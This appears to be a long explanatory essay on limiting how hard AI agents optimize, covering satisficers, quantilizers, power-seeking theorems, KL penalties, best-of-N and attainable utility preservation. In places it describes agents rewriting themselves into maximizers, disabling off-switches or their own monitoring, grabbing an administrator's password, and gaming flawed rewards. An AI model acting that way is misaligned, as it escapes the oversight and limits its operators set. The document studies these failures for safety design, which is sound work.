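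The broom's behavior depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass. If it considers short plans first and takes the first one that passes, it will probably carry twenty buckets. If it picks at random from every plan that passes, the danger depends on how many of those plans are drastic. Quantilizers are one attempt to specify this choice. An issuer would therefore have to examine the search procedure as well as the threshold, but a satisficer's designers may never have written down how it chooses among passing plans.

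### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

A satisficer might also turn itself into a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) points out that a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A maximizer in the satisficer's place would therefore do at least as well by the satisficer's own utility function, unless other agents punish maximizers. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer could count as a good enough plan, and it may be easier than working out a complicated plan of its own.

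A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5 (half of 8 plus half of 9). As a maximizer, she would turn down the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. She therefore has to become a maximizer before the toss to reach her target.

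Other readers objected that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself, because she could decide in advance to refuse the 9. Armstrong replied that a satisficer that plans ahead in this way already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. That is true of Sally's game, but if her target were 8.5, she could take the first prize and still reach it. A satisficer that chooses whole strategies has to act like a maximizer only when nothing less will reach its target.

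Another objection was that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would also satisfy it. Both points are right, but they support a weaker claim than the post's title. A satisficer doesn't generally want to become a maximizer, but its rule allows it to. The same is true of building one. A satisficer could meet its target by creating a helper that gathers as many resources as possible, and the helper might continue after the satisficer had finished.

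Another exchange under the post concerned the definition of a satisficer. Armstrong's example is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and which is content with an expected total of 9, so it will stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But a reader pointed out that it would also be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. Designers can rule out this gamble by having the agent maximize a score capped at 9. But that agent is a maximizer, so it has the same reason as the broom to keep checking that it has nine paperclips.

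An issuer can address self-rewriting without settling whether a satisficer would attempt it. The company that runs the payment agent can deny it access to its own code and weights and prevent it from starting other programs. An auditor can check those permissions directly. The same restrictions would hold for a maximizer, so the satisficing rule would contribute nothing to that part of the certificate.

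### Satisficing and power

Satisficing might still be worth having if it made an agent less inclined to acquire power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives reason to doubt that it does. Turner and Tadepalli define seeking power as moving to a position from which the agent could do well at many different goals. Staying alive is the simplest example.

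The paper illustrates the argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his goal assigns 10 points to one of these three outcomes, 5 to another and 0 to the third. There are six ways to do this. The table also includes a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer gets | Satisficer gets |
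|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Ghost or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Ghost or apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Ghost or cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Ghost or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Cherry or apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Cherry or apple |

The maximizer survives under four of the six goals. The satisficer has an even chance of survival under four goals and is certain to survive under the other two, so it also survives two-thirds of the time on average. A higher or lower threshold would give the same average, as long as at least one outcome met it. This is because swapping the points around treats all three outcomes alike, and two of the three require Pac-Man to be alive.

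Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Let *A* be a set of outcomes that don't require power, *B* a set that does, and θ the setting that determines the agent's goal. The function *f* gives the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in one of the sets. An agent is retargetable from *A* to *B* if, whenever it favours *A*, rearranging its goal in any of *n* distinct ways would make it favour *B*. Then, among all the rearrangements θ′ of any goal θ,

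$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\right| \;\ge\; n \left|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') < f(A \mid \theta')\}\right|$$

The goals that favour *B* outnumber those that favour *A* by at least *n* to one. For the Pac-Man maximizer, *n* is 2, and the count is four goals against two. *n* can be far larger when power makes many more outcomes available. The theorem covers any agent that chooses purely by the expected utility of outcomes, so it applies whatever threshold is chosen.

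They also argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early method called DQN couldn't learn to leave the first room, whatever goal it was rewarded for. A later method, Go-Explore, could find its way around the level, so many more goals would lead it out of the room.

The theorem is about how many goals lead to power, not how strongly an agent pursues it, so the word "seek" may overstate the result. Even an agent that picks an outcome at random meets Turner and Tadepalli's condition, because most of the outcomes lie on the side with more options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting rearranged goals is little help in predicting how an actual agent will behave, since an agent acts on the goal it has. The objection is to an earlier theorem about maximizers, but Turner and Tadepalli's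 extension relies on the same kind of count.

Thorstad illustrates the objection with a thought experiment. The earlier theorem implies that an agent would avoid shutdown under most goals, because an agent that is off can reach only one state. Suppose designers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same count, the agent would now enter Dreamland under most goals. Either designers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

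The objection shows that the theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will seek power. Designers don't pick goals by shuffling points among outcomes, and no one has shown that training does either. But the theorem still counts against satisficing as a safeguard. If an issuer is unsure which goal an agent has, a threshold doesn't make the power-seeking goals less common, so the issuer still needs evidence about the goal.

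### Limits at every level

Yudkowsky calls for limits at every level of an agent, so a correct goal for the whole agent would not be enough. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. The payment agent might have the finite task of paying this week's invoices by Friday, and a component that checks whether each invoice is genuine. If the component's goal is to be as certain as possible, it has the same problem as the broom, and could send suppliers endless queries or search for a way into their accounting systems. Soares argues that if designers can't tell whether any subprocess is an open-ended optimizer, the safety of the top-level goal may not matter.

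An auditor of conventional software could at least list the components and read the condition under which each one stops. A trained network may have no such components to cap, as in Yudkowsky's example of cars and planes. Proposals to make an AI unambitious by removing its "drive" or "emotion" have the same problem, because they assume that ambition is a separate part. An agent that maximizes expected utility would pursue its goal without such a part. Requiring limits at every level is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how to list the levels of a large network.

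### What an issuer could inspect

An issuer can fairly easily check that a user's instruction to an agent, such as "pay the invoices in this folder by Friday, and stop after two attempts at each", has a deadline and a stopping point, and that "keep our suppliers happy" has neither. But the issuer can't yet reliably tell which goal a trained network is pursuing. Soares compares training to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced people who use birth control. A network may likewise learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Soares therefore wants designers to be able to look inside a system and confirm what it is optimizing for. Thorstad, who is much less worried about such systems, agrees that current ones are still hard to interpret.

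Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research, the model refused because of the harm. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models are much less likely than simple programs to pursue a badly worded goal at all costs. Soares had argued in 2017, however, that a system can understand what people mean without that understanding changing its goal. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the request's limits, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do hours into a real task, with tools and a chance to succeed by exceeding those limits.

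Recent experience with long-running agents supports the caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, though training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An agent can therefore lose track of a limit stated only in its instructions before it finishes the task. It can also misjudge its limits. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence.

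Developers can measure how often this happens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope, and that it received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These test results help predict how the model will behave in similar work, but they don't show that it cannot exceed its scope, and the lower rate of misaligned behaviour may still be unacceptable.

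An issuer can get firmer evidence by enforcing the task's limits outside the model. The bank can accept payments only to the payees on this week's invoices, the agent's password can expire on Friday evening, and the company can cut off the agent's computing power after two hours. These limits roughly correspond to the bounded space, time and effort in Arbital's definition, and an auditor can check them without knowing the agent's goals. They limit the agent's work better than its consequences. Before its password expires, the agent could schedule payments for the following month or email a supplier the wrong bank details, so the auditor would also have to check what effects could outlast the task.

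## Quantilizers: a limit on how hard an agent optimizes

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which of the passing plans the agent will carry out. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an exact rule for that choice, and an agent that follows it is called a quantilizer. Quantilizing is a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it.

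A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by its proxy objective, the measurable goal that stands in for what its designers want. It keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

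Suppose Mickey has watched human helpers fill cauldrons for years and knows how often they choose each plan. The example below uses invented frequencies to show how his broom would behave.

| Plan | Chance of success | Human helpers | Broom at *q* = 0.1 | Broom at *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry five buckets | 0.02 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Carry twenty buckets | 0.97 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Carry twenty buckets, then check and top up | 0.99 | 9.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
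| Flood the workshop | 0.9999 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

At *q* = 1 the broom would copy the helpers. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to things the helpers sometimes do. Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 raises the broom's success rate from the helpers' average of 78% to 99%. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 percentage points and makes a flood ten times as likely.

### The guarantee

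A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it multiplies their probabilities by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action, that action gets only the probability left over, and lower-ranked actions get zero.

Write *D*(*a*) for the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of the action, which can be anything that is never negative. The designers don't have to know what the cost is or include it in the objective. Then

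$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If *q* is 0.01 and the base distribution's expected cost is 0.0001, the limit is 0.01. The broom's expected cost equals this limit if a flood costs 1 and the other plans cost nothing.

The proof doesn't use the proxy objective, so the guarantee would hold even if someone gave the broom the goal of causing floods. A certificate of boundedness needs a guarantee like this, one that doesn't depend on the system's goal. But the guarantee limits only the average harm, so a broom with a 1% chance of flooding the workshop may still do so on its first day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The pick is very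 likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples, whereas hard optimization might select the rotten one.

### When quantilizing is the best choice

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score on the proxy objective. Suppose the designers know only that the base distribution has an expected cost of at most *k*, and they want a guarantee of at most *k*/*q*. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does, the guarantee fails, because all of the cost might lie on that action. So every strategy with the guarantee must keep the probability of each action *a* within the cap *D*(*a*)/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under this cap by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next action, and so on until the probability runs out.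 By the same reasoning, a strategy that ever takes an action the base never takes has no guaranteed limit on its expected cost.

The result depends on what the designers left out of the objective. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the agent is given, and an implicit reward, which is hidden from it. Carey assumes that the demonstrators do reasonably well on the implicit reward, losing at most *k* on average. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how much implicit reward a single action could gain or lose.

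| Hidden gains | Hidden losses | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Unlimited | Quantilize |
| Unlimited | Limited | Either maximize or copy the demonstrators |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Copy the demonstrators |

Hidden gains are a problem for quantilizers because they can mask hidden losses in the demonstrators' average. Suppose the helpers occasionally ruin a floor but also notice leaks in the roof, which saves far more than the floors cost. Their average hidden loss looks like zero. A quantilizer that selects for full cauldrons might keep the habits that ruin floors and drop the ones that find leaks. Quantilizing suits the payment agent better because its payments could do great hidden harm but seldom do great hidden good.

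Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although its designer wanted it to travel. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the flawed objective gamed it in every task (the robot leaned forward and fell over), and the quantilizers did better than that agent each time. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

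### Many small choices

The guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at every step, each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by 1/*q*, so *n* independent steps can multiply it by (1/*q*)ⁿ. At *q* = 0.1, three steps can multiply it by 1,000.

For example, a thief in the accounts department might need to register a false supplier, change the payment limit and approve an invoice. If a clerk would take each step by mistake one time in a hundred, independently, the clerk would complete the sequence once in a million attempts. A payment agent that quantilizes each step at *q* = 0.1 could take each step one time in ten, and complete the sequence once in a thousand attempts.

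The factor compounds when actions build on one another, as they do in most work that people would give to an agent. It doesn't compound if each action causes its own separate harm, because the harms then add up. To keep the overall factor to 10 across 30 steps that build on one another, the designers would have to set *q* at about 0.93 for each step, which is close to pure imitation. They could instead have the agent quantilize once, over complete plans. The factor would then be 1/*q* for the entire job, but they would need a trusted distribution over complete plans, which are much harder to collect than examples of single steps.

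### Optimization measured in bits

The fraction *q* can also be read as a limit of log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection. Halving the set of acceptable actions uses one bit, so keeping the top hundredth uses about 6.6 bits. Three choices at *q* = 0.1 use about 3.3 bits each, or 10 bits in total. Bits are easier to track over a long task because they add across choices, while the factors of 1/*q* multiply.

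This reading has led to the objection that a quantilizer might be no safer than a boxed superintelligence. In a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one of the first 1/*q* plans will be in the top fraction *q*, and its number takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits to write down. A perfect optimizer that could send only that many bits to the outside world would therefore do roughly as well as the quantilizer. But restricting an AI's output is an old idea with known weaknesses, as the case of oracles shows.

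How serious this is depends on the base distribution. If it covers all possible computer programs and favours short ones, a program that builds a maximizer may be short enough to have a noticeable share of the probability, and a few bits would be enough to select it. If the base distribution is a clerk's behaviour, a dangerous plan might have a probability of one in a million, so selecting it would take about 20 bits. A quantilizer limited to 6.6 bits could raise that probability to at most one in 10,000. An issuer therefore can't interpret the bit limit without knowing how many bits it would take to select the dangerous actions.

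Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer to do its work, as a satisficer might, also depends on the base distribution. MIRI argues that it rarely will if such delegation is very unlikely under that distribution. A quantilizer based on a clerk's behavior would seldom write an optimizing program, because clerks hardly ever do, but one based on a software engineer's behavior might do so every week. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

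### Goldilocks' law

A quantilizer limits harm relative to a trusted source. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens without such a limit, when an agent knows its environment well and maximizes an imperfect objective. In their model, a designer values outcomes according to a true reward function, *r*\*, and the agent gets a proxy, *r̂*, fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

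Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with uninformed policies, which contain no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best that any uninformed policy can achieve is the baseline, *V*₀. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary objective would do far worse, because it would rearrange the world to suit the objective. They set a safety threshold, *V*†, between these two levels and call any performance below it catastrophic, so under this definition only a highly competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

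Their first theorem gives the least information about *r*\* that a proxy must contain if a capable agent is to stay above the threshold. In a simplified version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a fraction *s* of outcomes are safe, and the agent will be able to reach any given outcome with probability *p*. Then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, s\big)$$

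The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the designer's wishes. On the right, *d* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability *V*† to one that lands heads with probability *s*.

The proof sorts the outcomes into 1/*p* groups and assumes that only one group will be reachable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the groups. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent must reach a safe outcome half the time, the proxy needs about 4 bits per group, or about 4 million bits for a million groups.

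That is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They consider a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem concerns only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which could be far fewer than those needed to describe it in full. The true figure depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

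The theorem also relies on strong independence assumptions. It treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other outcome's value, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. This is why the bits add up across the groups. A designer who could teach one general rule, such as "never loosen the safety thresholds on the power grid", might cover a million groups at once. The model also assumes that what the agent can reach is unrelated to what the designer values. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes, but none between clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain large, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. They leave weaker forms of independence to future work.

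Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent under a limit. The agent chooses a distribution over policies, *P*, that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat r] \;-\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where *P*₀ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent just follows *P*₀. For any number of bits, however small, the theorem shows that some proxy with no more than that much information and some positive λ will beat the baseline. The only condition is that some of the policies in *P*₀ must sometimes be better than others.

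To prove it, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. As λ rises from zero, the agent's true performance at first improves at a rate proportional to the variation in value among the baseline policies. A little optimization therefore helps even when the proxy is very poor.

The theorem proves that a safe and useful setting exists but doesn't show how to find it. It also assumes a convenient proxy, one whose errors are as likely to favour good outcomes as bad ones. In one of Marklund and colleagues' own examples, an agent that manages a power grid is scored on reducing outages, so it loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. This proxy's errors consistently favour harmful outcomes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that optimizing it even slightly would help.

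Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about finding the right setting. Their paper, *Take Goodhart Seriously*, refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization of a general-purpose AI becomes harmful, and conclude that developers need a principled limit. If they are right, an issuer couldn't certify a value of λ by showing that it lies below that point. A quantilizer avoids this difficulty because its guarantee depends on the base distribution's cost and holds wherever that point is.

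### Staying close to a learned model

Developers of language models already use a relative of quantilization. When they train a model with reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from a base model that only predicts text. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result. If *R* is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

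$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer *y* by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. This is a much looser limit than a quantilizer's. Suppose the base model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and a faulty reward model scores it 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives the bad answer 69% of the time, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 gives it 1% of the time.

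The gap narrows if the reward is an answer's rank among the base model's own answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that training then makes only the top 5% of answers more likely when β = 0.01, and only the top 1% when β = 0.001. With this reward, no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely, so β behaves much like *q*.

Both methods are only as trustworthy as the base. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a base model trained to imitate people can be a poor substitute for them. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives those actions a small probability. An agent that seeks reward can then favor those actions while staying close to the imitator.

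Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and maximize reward from then on. Its program is only slightly longer than that of the hypothesis that people always behave normally, and past data fit both equally well, because the event has never happened. If the extra length is 20 bits, the imitator has to give the longer hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. An agent can then wait for the event and behave as a near-perfect maximizer afterwards, with a total drift of about 20 bits. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

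They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and got more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Its total drift from the base model over a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Agents allowed 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Agents allowed 10 nats moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

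A budget of 10 nats lets an agent settle on a behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often, and conclude that the agent had drifted further from people than from the model of people. The experiment is small and doesn't test the whole theory. The theorem requires behaviour that is simple because it is optimal, and silence is not simple for that reason. The experiment also allowed much more drift than a strict quantilizer would. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 over whole conversations has a budget of 4.6 nats. But if an imitator gives a one in 10,000 chance to something a person would never do, even that quantilizer can raise the chance to one in 100.

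They propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It considers every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. With high confidence, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the real demonstrator does, so limits measured relative to the imitator also hold relative to the demonstrator. No one yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent that relied on it would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

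### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses satisficers and quantilizers as ways to stop an agent from gaming its objective, even when its overseers can't detect the gaming. It concludes that they are unlikely to be worthwhile because they restrict all of the agent's planning. It notes that most methods of limiting optimization remain untried on frontier systems. The reference entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

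How much the cap reduces performance depends on the task. The broom gained nearly everything it could from a modest *q*, because human helpers already knew a good way to fill a cauldron. The loss is greatest when nobody knows how to do the job. If a chemist would hit on a working drug design one time in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten million. The same limit applies to any plan that people almost never think of, whether it is brilliant or terrible. Quantilizers are therefore a reasonable choice for paying invoices but a poor one for research. Marklund and colleagues accept that limits on capability reduce an AI's value, and suggest that agents could keep learning what people want as they work.

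### What a certifier would check

An issuer would have to examine the sampling procedure, the value of *q* and the base distribution. The sampling procedure is the easiest to examine if ordinary software carries it out. The software could draw 1,000 candidate plans from a base model, rank them with the proxy objective and pick one of the top ten at random. No plan would then be more than 100 times as likely as it is in the base model, and an auditor could confirm this by reading the code. A network trained to act like a quantilizer offers no such assurance, and how to train one is an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

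Developers often use a simpler procedure called best-of-*N*, which draws *N* answers and returns the one with the highest score. It can make an answer at most *N* times as likely as it is under the base model, so the auditor would need a firm limit on *N*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that as *N* grows, the chosen answers drift away from the model's typical ones and increasingly exploit errors in the reward model that scores them. A limit is still needed when a learned filter screens out unsafe answers. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) finds that the unsafe answers the filter misses become more likely to outrank all the safe ones as *N* rises. Capping how far selection can depart from the base model stops this growth but can't correct the filter's mistakes.

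The value of *q* is easy to read from the software, but the issuer also has to know how many choices it applies to and whether they build on one another. The base distribution is the hardest to check. Suppose the payment agent makes 10,000 payments during its six-month certificate, each a separate choice at *q* = 0.1, and the chance of any breach in that time must stay below one in 10,000. The base distribution's chance of a breach would then have to be below one in a billion per payment. To show that at 95% confidence from records alone, the issuer would need about three billion payments by human clerks without a breach.

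An issuer could do without those records by removing dangerous actions from the base distribution, since a quantilizer never takes an action with a base probability of zero. But someone would first have to list those actions, and the bank could then block them for any agent, quantilizer or not.

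## Attainable utility preservation: a penalty on changes in power

Someone has to list dangerous actions before they can be removed from a quantilizer's base distribution. Researchers working on low-impact AI try to avoid that step by adding a general penalty to the agent's objective for changing the world, so that designers only have to describe the task. A well-known version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

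### Measuring impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the agent this objective:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the agent's impact and μ is the weight on impact. The score *u* is capped so that no success at the task can justify an unlimited impact. Impact is measured against a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. One proposed measure, "twenty billion questions", compares the two worlds on a vast number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without changing some of them.

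Almost any action changes the world slightly, and chaotic processes can magnify the change. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They don't want to count this as high impact, so they compare what one could predict in advance about a world with the AI and a world without it.

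A low-impact AI may also be useless when people need a large effect. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, such an AI couldn't aim the laser that would deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs that each supply one coordinate, and calculating each one's penalty as if the other were switched off. One coordinate achieves nothing alone, so the penalty doesn't stop either AI from supplying its own. Low impact therefore has the same weakness as Wang's inability, since two agents may each have the property even if the pair does not.

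Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the states of the world that an agent can still reach. A simpler penalty, for making the starting state unreachable, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their measure, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\big(\rho(s';x) - \rho(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

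Here *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the state it is compared with, and ρ(*s*;*x*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach and so raises the penalty. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds.

### The AUP formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of *N* auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each goal *i*, the attainable utility *Q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. The agent's reward becomes

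$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ is the weight. The 2019 version divides the total change by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

Suppose the payment agent has one auxiliary goal, with an attainable utility of 5 if it does nothing. Action A pays an invoice in the usual way, earns a reward of 1.0 and leaves the attainable utility at 5. Action B first obtains an administrator's password, which speeds up the payment and earns a reward of 1.2, but raises the attainable utility to 9. The scaled change is 4/5, or 0.8, so with a weight of 0.5 the penalty is 0.4 and B scores 0.8. A has no penalty and scores 1.0, so the agent chooses A, although nobody told it that collecting passwords was bad.

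However, the agent will still accept the penalty if the reward is high enough. It would choose B if B's reward were above 1.4, or if the designers set the weight below 0.25.

AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. A penalty on losses alone would not, for example, discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be switched off and unable to pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown counts as a gain for almost all of them.

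### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline, the state with which the agent compares its effects, can create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because a world with eaten sushi differs from the one it started in. Using the world as it would be if the agent had never acted can create a different bad incentive. If the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break, it can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back.

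Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty then applies to the rescue only once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

A comparison over a single step can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so acting now seems to change little. With the settings in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. Simulating several more steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results fixes this, but it requires a model that can predict those results.

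Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five small boards where an agent can move around and push or remove objects. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. AUP with the stepwise baseline and simulated steps avoided all five side effects.

| Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Bumping into a person | No penalty |
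| Disabling the off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP without simulated steps; AUP with the starting state as baseline; AUP that counts only losses |
| Rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability; AUP compared with never having acted |
| Blocking a pallet that is moving toward a person | AUP with the starting state as baseline |

On the crate board, as few as five random goals were enough. This suggests that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, so a random sample can protect a goal that nobody wrote down. But each board had only dozens of states and one possible side effect.

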